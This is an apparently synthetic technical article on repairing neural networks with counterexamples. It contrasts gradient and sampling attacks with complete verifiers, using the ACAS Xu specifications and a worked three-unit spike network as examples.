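# Adversarial attacks and sound verifiers as sources of counterexamples when retraining neural networks

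## Specifications, counterexamples and the retraining loop

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the outputs come close to the desired ones on a collection of examples. A low error on these examples does not guarantee a correct output on any other input, and some uses need a guarantee. A network that gives steering advice to an aircraft, for example, may have to meet a condition on all of the infinitely many inputs in some region. Formal verification is the attempt to prove that a network meets such a condition. Neural network repair means changing a failing network's weights until it meets the condition.

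A common way to repair a network is to find inputs on which it fails, train it further using those inputs, and repeat until the search finds no more failures. Two kinds of program can supply the failures. An attack, or falsifier, searches for them, for example by following gradients or sampling, but cannot prove that none exist. A verifier reasons about the whole input region and returns "holds", "violated" or "unknown". The claims one can make about the finished network depend on which kind of program ran last and which weights it checked.

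### A specification for an aircraft network

A specification is a set of allowed inputs and a condition that the network's output must meet for each of them. The best-known examples concern ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that issues horizontal turn advice. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised doubts about whether certified avionics hardware had enough memory. They then explored replacing the table with 45 small networks that fit in less than 3 megabytes.

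In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) wrote formal specifications for these networks and checked them with their own verifier. Each network takes five inputs: the distance and angle to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Six layers of 50 units follow. Each unit forms a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant and applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The network then outputs five scores, for "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system issues the advice with the lowest score.

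Property 2 restricts three of the inputs: the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away, the own aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or faster, and the intruder flies at 60 feet per second or slower. The two angles are unrestricted. On all such inputs, the score for "clear of conflict" must not be the highest of the five, which means that flying on must never rank as the worst choice.

Katz and colleagues checked property 2 on 36 of the networks and found that 35 violated it. They report that this later turned out to be acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. A violation therefore shows that the network and the specification disagree, but someone still has to judge which is at fault. For property 8, the network was judged to be at fault. The verifier found an input on which one network departed from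 the lookup table, simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network.

### Counterexamples and the satisfaction function

A counterexample is an input in the specified set on which the network's output breaks the condition. A satisfaction function helps in the search for one by measuring how close an output y is to breaking the condition. Its value is negative exactly when the condition fails. *SpecRepair* (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues, 2021) builds such functions from the parts of a condition. An inequality written as g(y) ≥ 0 contributes the value g(y). The function takes the largest value among inequalities joined by "or" and the smallest among those joined by "and".

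For property 2, with y₁ as the score for "clear of conflict", the result is

s(y) = max(y₂, y₃, y₄, y₅) − y₁.

If y₁ is 20 and the highest of the other scores is 23, then s = 3 and the input passes. If y₁ rises to 25, then s = −2 and the input is a counterexample. A tie gives s = 0, which passes. The maximum must exclude y₁, because otherwise s could never be negative and every network would pass. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) gives the function with the maximum taken over all five scores. This must be a slip of notation, since the paper's experiments repair networks that violate the property, but the same slip in a specification file would make a "holds" verdict worthless.

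The margin is the smallest value of the satisfaction function s over the input set. The specification holds if the margin is zero or more and fails if it is negative, so verification means finding the minimum of s, or at least its sign. The margin's size depends on the units of s, so multiplying s by ten makes every margin ten times as large but changes no verdict.

### The loop

With these pieces the retraining loop runs as follows.

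1. Search the input set for points where the satisfaction function is negative.
2. Add the points found to a list.
3. Retrain the network so that it meets the condition on every point in the list while still doing its original job well.
4. Search the whole input set again, now with the new weights.
5. If the search finds another counterexample, go back to step 2. If it finds nothing, stop.

Bauer-Marquart and colleagues balance the two aims of step 3 by adding a penalty to the ordinary training loss. Each listed counterexample adds μ · max(0, −s), which is zero once the network satisfies the specification at that point and grows with the size of the violation. The weight μ starts at 1. If a training run ends without removing the counterexample, they double μ and resume training. The original ACAS Xu training data are not public, so they sampled inputs uniformly and used the old network's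 scores as targets. Doing the original job well therefore means staying close to the old network.

Old points stay on the list because every weight affects the network's response to many inputs, so a change that removes one failure can bring back an earlier one or create a new one where the network was fine before. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, give this as a reason to avoid retraining the controllers they study, and patch individual cells of the controller instead. It is also why step 4 covers the whole input set and not just the neighbourhood of the last failure.

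### Infinitely many constraints and a finite list

Boetius and colleagues state the task behind the loop as a constrained optimisation problem. Write θ for the weights, N_θ for the network with those weights, J(θ) for the training loss and X for the set of allowed inputs. The full problem is

minimise J(θ) subject to s(N_θ(x)) ≥ 0 for every x in X.

Every point of X contributes a constraint, so there are infinitely many, and no training procedure can go through them one at a time. The loop works on a smaller problem. After n rounds that each added one counterexample, the list holds x₁, …, xₙ, and step 3 solves

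minimise J(θ) subject to s(N_θ(xᵢ)) ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, n.

Weights that meet all the constraints of the full problem also meet the n listed ones, so the smaller problem is a relaxation of the full one. Its lowest loss is at most that of the full problem, but its solution may still violate constraints of the specification that are not listed.

The relaxation pays off when the search in step 4 is exhaustive. Suppose the search establishes that the margin is not negative. The current weights then satisfy every constraint of the full problem. They also minimise the loss under fewer constraints, so no other weights that satisfy the full set can do better, and the loop has solved the infinite problem with a finite list. The argument uses the non-negative margin as a fact. If step 4 is an attack that came back empty-handed, the fact is missing, and all that remains certain is that the network passes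 on the listed points. (Real training rarely reaches an exact minimum either, which weakens the claim about the loss but leaves the claim about the specification intact.)

Nothing so far guarantees that the loop stops. Boetius and colleagues prove that it does for some simple models, such as linear regression on an input set with flat sides. The worst counterexample is then always at a corner of the set. Because there are finitely many corners, the search must eventually return one that the model has already been retrained to pass, and the loop stops. The proof does not carry over to networks with hidden layers, where the worst point can lie anywhere inside the set and can move whenever the weights change. For unbounded input sets, they construct a case in which the loop runs forever. They leave the question open for neural networks on bounded input sets, which is the case that matters for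 ACAS Xu. They also show that the guarantee for linear models is lost if the search returns arbitrary counterexamples instead of the worst ones. In practice, people limit the number of rounds or hours, and a loop that reaches the limit has failed to repair the network.

### Verdicts, and the words "sound" and "complete"

A "violated" verdict is easy to check because it can come with a counterexample that anyone can run through the network, whereas a "holds" verdict has no such witness. The yearly competition for verifiers builds this difference into its rules. When tools disagree, the tool that reports a violation must produce a valid counterexample, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). A correct "holds" or "violated" earns 10 points, a wrong result loses 150, and a timeout, an error or an "unknown"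 scores zero. In the raw competition output, "unsat" (unsatisfiable) means that the specification holds and "sat" means that the network violates it, because the specification files describe the counterexample rather than the desired behaviour.

A verifier may return "unknown" because it ran out of time or because its estimates of the network's outputs are too coarse to decide the case. In neither situation has it found a failure, and Kresse and colleagues stress that being unable to certify a controller does not show that the controller is unsafe. An "unknown" result gives the retraining loop no counterexample to add to its list and no justification for stopping. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues got this result on 2 of their 36 ACAS Xu repair cases, where they kept the verifier's default time limit and gave up.

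A verifier is sound if it never returns "holds" when a counterexample exists. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every case it accepts with "holds" or "violated". Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. A "holds" verdict is a certificate for one set of weights, one specification and one model of the arithmetic. That model is usually the real-valued model, which treats the network as a function computed with exact real numbers. A certificate for the real-valued model does not cover the deployed program, which is the network as it runs with a particular number format, order of operations, library and hardware. Nor does a certificate carry over when the weights change. The final pass is the verification run made after the last change to the weights.

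Papers define "sound" and "complete" differently, so the same attack can carry opposite labels in two papers. Boetius and colleagues call a search for counterexamples sound if the counterexamples it finds are genuine, meaning that the values it reports come from real inputs and so can never lie below the true minimum. They call it complete if it always finds a counterexample when one exists. Under these definitions, a gradient attack is sound but incomplete. They reserve the word "verifier" for searches that are both sound and complete.

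*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines soundness and completeness in terms of the positive verdict. A method is sound if everything it declares true is true, which matches the definition above, and complete if it declares every true property true. Under these definitions, an attack that returns "true" whenever it finds no counterexample is complete, because it always returns "true" on a network that has none. It is not sound, because it also returns "true" when it misses counterexamples that exist. Both papers are consistent and describe the same behaviour, but a reader who sees an attack called "sound" should check whether the word means that the counterexamples it found are real or that there are no others.

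### A network with one narrow spike

ACAS Xu is too large to follow by hand. A network with one input and three ReLU units is enough to show where the loop can go wrong. Let x range over [0, 1] and define

t(x) = ReLU(x − 0.699) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.7) + ReLU(x − 0.701),

f(x) = 1 − k·t(x), with k = 2000.

The specification requires f(x) ≥ 0 for every x in [0, 1], so the output itself is the satisfaction function. Up to x = 0.699 all three units give zero, so t is zero. It then rises with slope 1 to 0.001 at x = 0.7, falls back to zero at x = 0.701, and stays there because the three terms cancel. The output f is therefore 1 everywhere except on an interval 0.002 wide, where it drops to −1 at x = 0.7. It is negative only between 0.6995 and 0.7005, so the counterexamples fill one thousandth of the input set. The margin is −1. For any other positive k it is 1 − k/1000, so the specification holds exactly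 when k is at most 1000.

Suppose retraining may change only k, and the training loss is (k − 2000)², which penalises any departure from the original network. The first search returns x = 0.6996, where t = 0.0006 and f = −0.2. This adds one constraint to the list, 1 − 0.0006·k ≥ 0, and the smallest change that satisfies it lowers k to about 1,667. This raises f to zero at x = 0.6996, but f is still about −0.67 at x = 0.7, and counterexamples remain between 0.6996 and 0.7004.

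If the second search returns x = 0.7, the new constraint forces k down to 1,000, the margin rises to zero and the specification holds in exact arithmetic. Satisfying the constraint at this point satisfies it everywhere else, because the spike is deepest there for every k. If the second search misses the remaining interval, which is 0.0008 wide, the loop stops at k ≈ 1,667 because it has no new counterexample to add, and the network still violates the specification.

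## Counterexamples from gradient attacks and sampling

On the spike network, whether retraining succeeded depended on which point the second search happened to return. The two kinds of attack both try to minimise the satisfaction function s over the input set X, and can stop at the first negative value. Gradient attacks start at a point in X and follow the slope of s downhill. Sampling methods evaluate the network at many points and don't need gradients.

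### Projected gradient descent

To train a network, a program computes how the loss changes with each weight. With the weights fixed, the same method can compute the gradient ∇s, which lists the slope of s with respect to each input. Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses this gradient to move towards a violation. When X is a box, meaning each input has its own lower and upper limit, the attack runs as follows.

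1. Choose a starting point in the box, usually at random.
2. Compute ∇s at the current point.
3. Move every input by a step of length α in the direction that lowers s, so that x becomes x − α·sign(∇s).
4. Project the result onto the box by moving any input that has left its range back to the nearest limit.
5. If s is now negative, return the point as a counterexample. Otherwise go back to step 2, up to a fixed number of steps.
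6. If the steps run out, restart from a new random point, up to a fixed number of restarts.

Step 3 uses only the signs of the slopes, not their sizes. In a box, each input can vary over its whole range independently of the others, so if s were linear, its minimum would lie at a corner that the signs alone would identify. For a network like those of ACAS Xu, whose inputs include distances and angles, α has to be scaled to the range of each input.

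Most research on these attacks concerns image classifiers. For these classifiers, the specification requires the network to keep its answer when each pixel of a correctly classified image changes by at most ε. The input set is a box centred on the original image, and s is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. Many attacks maximise the training loss instead of minimising s, which reverses the sign in step 3. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) used typical settings on small pictures of clothing, with 20 steps of length 0.25ε and three random starts, and kept the worst result for each image.

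An older attack, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step of length ε from the original image. That step would find the worst point if the loss were linear across the box. PGD takes many short steps because the loss is not linear.

### Step sizes and vanishing gradients

PGD can fail to find counterexamples even when a network has many. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many failures to the fixed step size and the loss function that the attack maximizes.

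With a fixed step, the loss tended to level off below the best achievable value, whatever the step size. Auto-PGD instead starts with a step of 2ε, the full width of the box, and checks its progress at set points in the run. It halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps improved the objective, or if the best value has stopped improving. It then resumes from the best point so far.

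Rounding can make gradient attacks fail when they use cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. This loss depends on the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. When that probability is very close to 1, the computed gradient can be exactly zero, which leaves the attack no direction to follow. In one published classifier of small colour photographs, nearly every entry of the gradient vanished this way. Croce and Hein divided all its class scores by a constant, which does not change any classification, and PGD then measured the network's weakness much more accurately.

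The satisfaction function avoids this problem because it compares the raw scores, but it is not always the best guide. Croce and Hein tested it, with the sign reversed and under the name CW loss, against a version divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Dividing changes the path of the attack but not which inputs are counterexamples. On individual models, the undivided version did up to 21% worse than the divided one and never more than 5% better.

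AutoAttack combines two versions of Auto-PGD with two existing attacks, one of which, Square Attack, uses no gradients. In tests on more than 50 classifiers whose developers had published robustness figures, AutoAttack showed that the true figure was lower in all but one case. For 13 models, the drop exceeded 10%.

### Sampling and global optimisation

The simplest search draws points at random from X and evaluates s at each. Zero gradients do not affect it, but it ignores earlier results when choosing new points. Global black-box optimisation uses the values of s at earlier points to choose later ones, also without access to the network's internals. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues search this way in SpecRepair, passing s and the limits of X to an off-the-shelf optimiser. This search is fast but can miss counterexamples, so they call the verifier only when the optimiser finds no more.

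SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 verification competition, first evaluates the network on a Sobol sequence, a list of points that covers a box more evenly than random points do. It then refines the most promising points with a global and a local optimiser, and searches for violations around the optima. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant, searches for counterexamples with PGD. The results in Ladner and colleagues allow a rough comparison. SobolBox found 42 of the 47 violated ACAS Xu cases, and SuperSimple found 38. On a sentence classification benchmark with 30 inputs, SuperSimple found all 662 known violations, while SobolBox found only 203.

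The number of inputs probably explains much of this reversal, because the number of points needed to cover a box grows exponentially with its dimension, while a single gradient gives a direction for all inputs at once. Time limits may also have contributed. They averaged about 20 seconds per case on the sentence benchmark and almost two minutes on ACAS Xu, where SobolBox often took more than a minute.

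SobolBox also answers "unsat" (the specification holds) when the range of outputs it has observed contains no violation. The true range can be wider, and its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". On a benchmark of image-generating networks, SobolBox found 10 violations where the two leading verifiers found 12, and it received two penalties. Two false "unsat" answers would explain both the shortfall and the penalties, but the competition's totals do not separate wrong verdicts from missing counterexamples.

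### Adversarial training as an early form of the loop

People retrained networks on their own failures before they had formal specifications for them. Boetius and colleagues count the work of Goodfellow and colleagues, who added fast-gradient-sign examples to the training data, among the methods that alternate between finding violations and removing them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put this kind of training, known as adversarial training, into a general form:

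minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of max L(θ, x + δ, y), with the maximum over all δ in S.

Here θ is the weights, x a training image, y its correct class, L the loss and S the set of allowed changes. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. In practice, PGD attacks the current network on each batch, and the training step uses the altered images in place of the originals.

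Unlike the retraining loop, adversarial training keeps no list of old counterexamples, because it generates new ones at every step. It also minimises an average loss instead of imposing a constraint at every point, so it can end with many violations remaining. Under the strongest attacks that Mądry and colleagues tried, their best networks correctly classified more than 89% of handwritten digits but only 46% of small colour photographs.

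They argued that a small inner maximum guarantees that no allowed change can fool the network. This is true of the exact maximum, but PGD gives only a lower bound on it. To show that PGD comes close, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better, but they conceded that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) later deliberately built networks with such hidden counterexamples.

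### Attack-based robustness figures in 2025 and 2026

Researchers usually report robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which an attack finds no counterexample. AutoAttack is still the standard attack for RobustBench, the reference benchmark for these figures, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). Certified accuracy counts only images for which a verifier has proved that no counterexample exists. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that the AutoAttack figure can never be below the certified one. The true share of robust images lies between the two, so the attack figure is an upper limit.

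That limit can be far too high. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked 42 pretrained image networks with 10 steps of PGD and then with 200. Of the images that the widely used ViT-B/16 classified correctly before the attacks, it still classified 60.1% correctly under the 10-step attack and 8.4% under the 200-step attack. This share fell by only 2 percentage points for DINO ViT-S/16, but by at least 20 points for 17 of the 42 networks.

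The survival rate under the short attack did not predict these losses; its rank correlation with them was −0.006. From the same attack, Huang and colleagues also measured how much further ten steps lowered the margin on an image than a single step did, relative to the drop that the gradient predicted. The typical size of this extra drop had a rank correlation of 0.811 with the later losses. This measurement helps in deciding which networks to test harder, but the harder test is still needed, and it took 41 GPU-hours, compared with about 2 for the short attack. Even 200 steps were not enough to find every counterexample. In a follow-up on five networks, 500 steps broke 27.9% of the images in the worst-affected group that had survived 200.

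A levelled-off loss is weak evidence that an attack has run for enough steps. Durgule took it as a sign that 20 steps were enough, but in Croce and Hein's experiments, fixed-step runs levelled off at values that Auto-PGD went on to exceed. The loss curve is also a poor guide to robustness, since Durgule measured similar average losses for trained networks with substantially different robust accuracy.

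Problems also arise from how people run the attacks. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) point to mismatched models, unverified attack code and unequal computing budgets, and offer a benchmark that ranks attack implementations under the same conditions. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) identifies gradient masking and obfuscation as the most common reasons for incorrect robustness claims. Such defences hide useful gradients from the attack without removing the counterexamples.

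### The asymmetry between a find and a failed search

Every point an attack evaluates gives an upper bound on the margin. If the value at a point is negative, the margin is negative and the point is a counterexample. If the lowest value found is 0.4, the margin is at most 0.4 but could still be negative.

One run of the network is enough to check a counterexample, even if it came from a buggy attack or a guess. The organisers of the 2026 competition ran each submitted input through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a common program for executing networks, and required the input to lie exactly within the specified set. This check caught invalid counterexamples. A last-minute bug in a tool called Agate corrupted the counterexamples it wrote out, and the organisers recorded 955 wrong or missing results for it.

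Whether an input near the boundary is a counterexample may depend on the program that runs the network. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes counterexamples that violated the specification on one machine but might not on another because of rounding. The 2026 rules therefore have a separate category for counterexamples whose outputs meet the violation condition only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴. A tool that submits one keeps its points, but the counterexample cannot be used to refute another tool's "holds" result.

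If the check runs the deployed program, a failure it confirms is real in that program, even if exact arithmetic would give a different result. A borderline counterexample that does not reproduce does little harm in retraining, because it adds only one unnecessary constraint.

A failed search shows only that the network passed at the points tried. The attack returns the same empty result whether X contains no counterexamples, the gradients vanished, the steps were too long or the budget was too small.

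### Attacks on the spike network

In the spike network, f is constant outside the interval from 0.699 to 0.701, so the gradient is zero everywhere outside it. PGD that starts outside the interval never moves, whether it runs for 20 steps or 5,000.

A random start lands on the spike with probability 0.002. On the left side f falls with slope −2,000, so PGD moves right, and on the right side it moves left. The counterexamples fill an interval 0.001 wide in the middle, which steps shorter than 0.001 cannot jump over. With such steps, every start on the spike leads to a counterexample. The probability that 1,000 restarts all miss the spike is

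0.998^1000 ≈ 13.5%.

PGD does worse with longer steps. The input set has a half-width of 0.5, so Durgule's ratio of 0.25ε gives a step of 0.125. An attack that starts at 0.6992 moves to 0.8242 in its first step and stays there because the gradient is zero. With this step, PGD succeeds only if its starting point is already a counterexample. Auto-PGD returns to its best point each time it halves the step, but a run of 100 iterations halves the initial step of 1 at most eight times, to about 0.004, which is still twice the width of the spike.

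Plain sampling finds a violation only if a sample lands in the violating interval, which each sample does with probability 0.001. The chance that 1,000 samples all miss is 0.999^1000 ≈ 37%, so PGD with short steps does better for the same number of starting points. However, it may do worse for the same amount of computation. If every restart uses 20 steps regardless of the gradient, 1,000 restarts require 20,000 evaluations, and the chance that 20,000 plain samples all miss is about two in a billion. An attack can avoid wasting steps where the gradient is zero by abandoning a start as soon as that happens.

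After the first repair, with k at about 1,667, the violating interval is only 0.0008 wide, and 1,000 samples miss it with a probability of about 45%. A loop that relied on 1,000 samples would therefore stop too early almost half the time. The spike is as wide as before, so PGD with short steps still misses the interval with a probability of 13.5%.

### What a clean random sample supports

Random samples can support a numerical claim, although it is weaker than the specification. Take a fixed network, and let p be the share of X, by volume, on which it violates the condition. Draw N points uniformly and independently. Each point passes with probability 1 − p, so the probability that all of them pass is

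(1 − p)^N ≤ e^(−pN).

If p were greater than ln(1/δ)/N, this probability would be less than δ. After N samples without a failure, one can therefore claim that

p ≤ ln(1/δ)/N with confidence 1 − δ.

The confidence means that a network with a larger violating share would pass the test with a probability below δ. It is not the probability that this particular network meets the specification.

If a million uniform random samples contain no counterexample, then with 95% confidence the network fails on at most ln(20)/1,000,000, or about 3·10⁻⁶, of the input volume. A failure region below this limit can still span a sizable part of every input's range, because volume shrinks quickly as the number of inputs grows. A region that covers 5% of the range of each of the five ACAS Xu inputs takes up 0.05⁵ ≈ 3.1·10⁻⁷ of the volume, about a tenth of the limit. If the network failed throughout this region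 and nowhere else, a million samples would all miss it with a probability of about 73%. Lowering the limit to the size of this region would require about 9.6 million samples without a counterexample. With 30 inputs, a region that spans half of every range takes up 9.3·10⁻¹⁰ of the volume, and lowering the limit to that size at the same confidence would require more than three billion samples.

The argument also applies to PGD restarts if the starting points are random and independent, and it then limits the share of starting points from which the attack succeeds. The 100,000 restarts of Mądry and colleagues put this share at no more than 3·10⁻⁵ for each image, with 95% confidence. Their digit images have 784 pixels, so a smaller box that covers 98.6% of each pixel's range fills less than 3·10⁻⁵ of the whole box's volume. The starting points that lead to a much worse result could therefore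 fill a region almost as wide as the whole box in every direction, and 100,000 restarts could still miss it.

### Samples used in retraining, and chosen inputs

The derivation assumes that the network was fixed before sampling, and retraining on the same samples breaks this assumption. Suppose 1,000 samples reveal three counterexamples, and training then continues until the network passes at all 1,000 points. Testing those points again will find no counterexamples, whatever share of inputs now violates the property. A flexible enough network could pass at every sampled point and fail everywhere between them.

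Boetius and colleagues refer to scenario optimisation, a theory of reusing samples in this way. It relates a solution that satisfies a finite set of sampled constraints to the probability of violating a new one. Its standard guarantees apply to convex problems, in which every local minimum is global, but training a neural network is not a convex problem.

The straightforward remedy is to draw a new sample after each round of retraining, but a loop that stops at the first clean sample still has several chances to stop by luck. If the loop can run for up to R rounds, each test needs a confidence of 1 − δ/R for the overall confidence to be 1 − δ, and the limit becomes ln(R/δ)/N. With 20 rounds and a million new samples in each, this doubles the limit at 95% confidence to about 6·10⁻⁶. The calculation does not apply to points from a Sobol sequence, which are not independent, or to points chosen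 by an optimiser.

Even a valid limit on p applies only to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the samples. In real use, inputs are rarely spread evenly over X. On the original spike network p is 0.001, but if the system spends most of its time near x = 0.7, it will fail most of the time. Sampling from recorded inputs would give a more relevant figure, as long as conditions stay the same. Neither figure applies when an adversary chooses the input, because the adversary needs only one counterexample and PGD may find it directly.

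Samples can prove the specification only when combined with a Lipschitz bound, a proven limit on how fast s changes between samples.

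## Counterexamples from complete verifiers

A complete verifier can search a ReLU network exhaustively, without sampling, because the network consists of finitely many linear pieces. Each unit is either on and passes its input through unchanged, or off and outputs zero. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, every layer, and therefore the whole network, computes a linear function plus a constant. The verifier searches these patterns until it finds a counterexample or has ruled out every pattern.

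### Linear pieces

The inputs that produce a given pattern form a region with flat sides. Each unit contributes one linear inequality on its input z, which is z ≥ 0 if the unit is on and z ≤ 0 if it is off. A violation of property 2 adds four more inequalities, because "clear of conflict" has the highest score exactly when y₁ exceeds each of the other four scores. The region contains a counterexample if all these inequalities have a common solution. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can efficiently check whether they do, and it can also find the lowest value of a linear function over the region.

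The spike network has four pieces.

| Range of x | Units that are on | f(x) | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.699 | none | 1 | 1 |
| 0.699 to 0.7 | first | 1 − 2000·(x − 0.699) | −1, at x = 0.7 |
| 0.7 to 0.701 | first and second | 1 − 2000·(0.701 − x) | −1, at x = 0.7 |
| 0.701 to 1 | all three | 1 | 1 |

A linear function on an interval reaches its minimum at an endpoint, so evaluating f at 0, 0.699, 0.7, 0.701 and 1 is enough to prove that its minimum is −1.

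Three units have 2³ = 8 patterns, but only four occur. For instance, the second unit cannot be on while the first is off, because x would have to be both at least 0.7 and at most 0.699. An ACAS Xu network has 300 units and therefore 2³⁰⁰, or about 2·10⁹⁰, patterns. That is too many for any program to check one by one, so practical verifiers rule out large groups of patterns at once.

### The mixed-integer encoding

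A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, use such variables to record which units are on. Let z be a unit's input and v its output, and suppose that z stays between l and u for every allowed network input. If u ≤ 0, the unit is always off and v = 0. If l ≥ 0, it is always on and v = z. Units of either kind are stable and need no extra variable. Any other unit is unstable and gets a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

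v ≥ 0, v ≥ z, v ≤ u·a, v ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

If a = 1, the last constraint becomes v ≤ z. Together with v ≥ z, this gives v = z, and v ≥ 0 then gives z ≥ 0, so the unit is on. If a = 0, the third constraint becomes v ≤ 0, so v = 0, and v ≥ z then gives z ≤ 0. The last constraint becomes z ≥ l, which always holds. So the four constraints reproduce the ReLU exactly.

The full program minimises s subject to these constraints, the linear equations between layers, and the limits of the input set X. For the first unit of the spike network, z = x − 0.699, so l = −0.699 and u = 0.301. All three units are unstable.

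The bounds l and u must contain every value that z can take. If u is too small, the constraints exclude some inputs, and the search misses any counterexample among them. Bounds that are too wide exclude no inputs but slow the search. Tjeng and colleagues first compute bounds quickly by interval arithmetic, which combines the lowest and highest possible values of the terms in each sum. They tighten these bounds with linear programming only if the sign of z is still undetermined.

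This preparation makes the resulting program faster to solve. In a test on a classifier of handwritten digits, calculating the bounds took an average of 3.44 seconds per image, and solving the program took only 0.08 seconds. The solver did not have to branch in at least half the cases. When Tjeng and colleagues calculated the bounds over all possible images instead of over the small box around each test image, the average search grew from about 2 nodes to 650, and the total time grew from 3.5 seconds to 58.

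A complete verifier computed the first exact robust accuracy for a digit classifier under pixel changes of up to 0.1. It found counterexamples for 4.38% of the test images and proved that none existed for the rest.

The encoding also covers convolutions, average pooling and the shortcut connections of residual networks, which are linear, and max pooling, which is piecewise linear. It cannot make a verifier complete for networks with smooth functions such as the sigmoid, because these have no linear pieces.

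### Satisfiability solvers

A satisfiability solver determines whether any values meet a set of constraints. To check a specification, one encodes the network, the input set and the negation of the required condition as constraints. A solution is a counterexample, and if there is no solution, the specification holds.

General-purpose solvers can treat each ReLU as a choice between two cases, but n units then produce up to 2ⁿ subproblems. *Reluplex* introduced a way to postpone the choice. It builds on the simplex method, a linear programming algorithm that keeps a trial value for every variable and corrects those that are out of range. Reluplex gives each unit separate variables for its input and output, and allows their values to violate the ReLU relation temporarily. It repairs a violation by changing one of the two values, and splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only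 after repairing the same unit five times.

Each split narrows the ranges of other variables, which may settle further units without splitting. In the ACAS Xu experiments, splitting on about 10% of the units often settled all the others. If the ranges contradict each other, the program finds which earlier split caused the contradiction and can undo several splits at once.

Reluplex far outperformed existing tools. On eight simple queries about two ACAS Xu networks, with a four-hour limit per query, none of four general satisfiability solvers answered more than two, and the mixed-integer solver Gurobi answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, each within 93 seconds. Real specifications were much harder. Property 1 requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed threshold when the intruder is distant and slow. Reluplex took about 110 hours in total and more than 1.5 million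 splits to prove it for 41 networks, and timed out on four others.

The verifier Marabou began as a new implementation of Reluplex with its own linear programming engine, according to *Marabou 2.0* (2024). NeuralSAT, an entrant in the 2026 competition, uses another technique from satisfiability solvers. When a combination of unit states leads to a contradiction, NeuralSAT adds a constraint that excludes that combination from the rest of the search.

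### Branch and bound

Branch and bound avoids searching a region if it can prove that the region contains no counterexample. It works as follows.

1. Compute a lower bound on s over the region, starting with the whole input set.
2. If the bound is zero or more, discard the region.
3. Otherwise, evaluate the network at a promising point in the region. If s is negative there, return the point as a counterexample.
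4. If not, split the region in two, either by fixing an unstable unit as on or off or by dividing the range of an input, and repeat the procedure for both parts.

The specification holds once no regions are left. Mixed-integer solvers use this method too. They can obtain the lower bound by relaxing the encoding to let each variable a take any value from 0 to 1. The relaxed program keeps every solution of the original and adds others, so its minimum cannot be higher.

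The repaired spike network with k = 1000 has a true minimum of 0. The relaxation allows the first unit's output to reach 0.301·x and the third's to reach 0.299·x, while the second can stay at zero up to x = 0.7. At that point t could be as high as 0.42, although its true value is 0.001. The lower bound on f is therefore 1 − 1000·0.42 = −419, while the network's actual output there is 0. The specification has no counterexample, but this bound is too low to prove it.

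One split on the second unit is enough. If that unit is off, x is at most 0.7, so the third unit is always off and the first unit's output is at most 0.001. If the second unit is on, x is at least 0.7 and the first unit is always on. With new bounds for the third unit, the relaxation again limits t to at most 0.001. In both halves f is at least 1 − 1000·0.001 = 0, so the specification holds. For the original network with k = 2000, the same split gives a lower bound of −1 in both halves. Since f is −1 at x = 0.7, −1 is the exact minimum.

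Larger networks need many splits, and solving a linear program after each one is slow. Bound propagation, which passes bounds through the network layer by layer, is much faster, but it could not fully account for the split units. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and Xu, 2021) solved this by adding an adjustable parameter for each split, which the program tunes to make the bound as tight as possible. The calculation runs well on graphics processors and made branch and bound up to three orders of magnitude faster than versions based on linear programming. The resulting verifier, α,β-CROWN, won the yearly competition in 2021, 2025 and 2026. For smaller networks, it can also use a mixed-integer program.

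### Worst-case cost and timeouts

*Reluplex* includes a proof that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check, but no known algorithm settles every case in time polynomial in the network's size. Such an algorithm would also make every other problem in NP solvable in polynomial time.

One benchmark in the 2026 competition turns random logical formulas into verification problems. Every clause in a formula joins three terms with "or", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all clauses. Each variable becomes a network input between 0 and 1. One output signals whether the formula is satisfied, and another is positive whenever any input is not exactly 0 or 1. A counterexample to the network's specification is then a solution to the formula. Ladner and colleagues report that four verifiers solved all 100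 formulas, which had up to 100 variables. This is consistent with NP-completeness, which concerns the hardest cases and does not rule out fast answers on many others.

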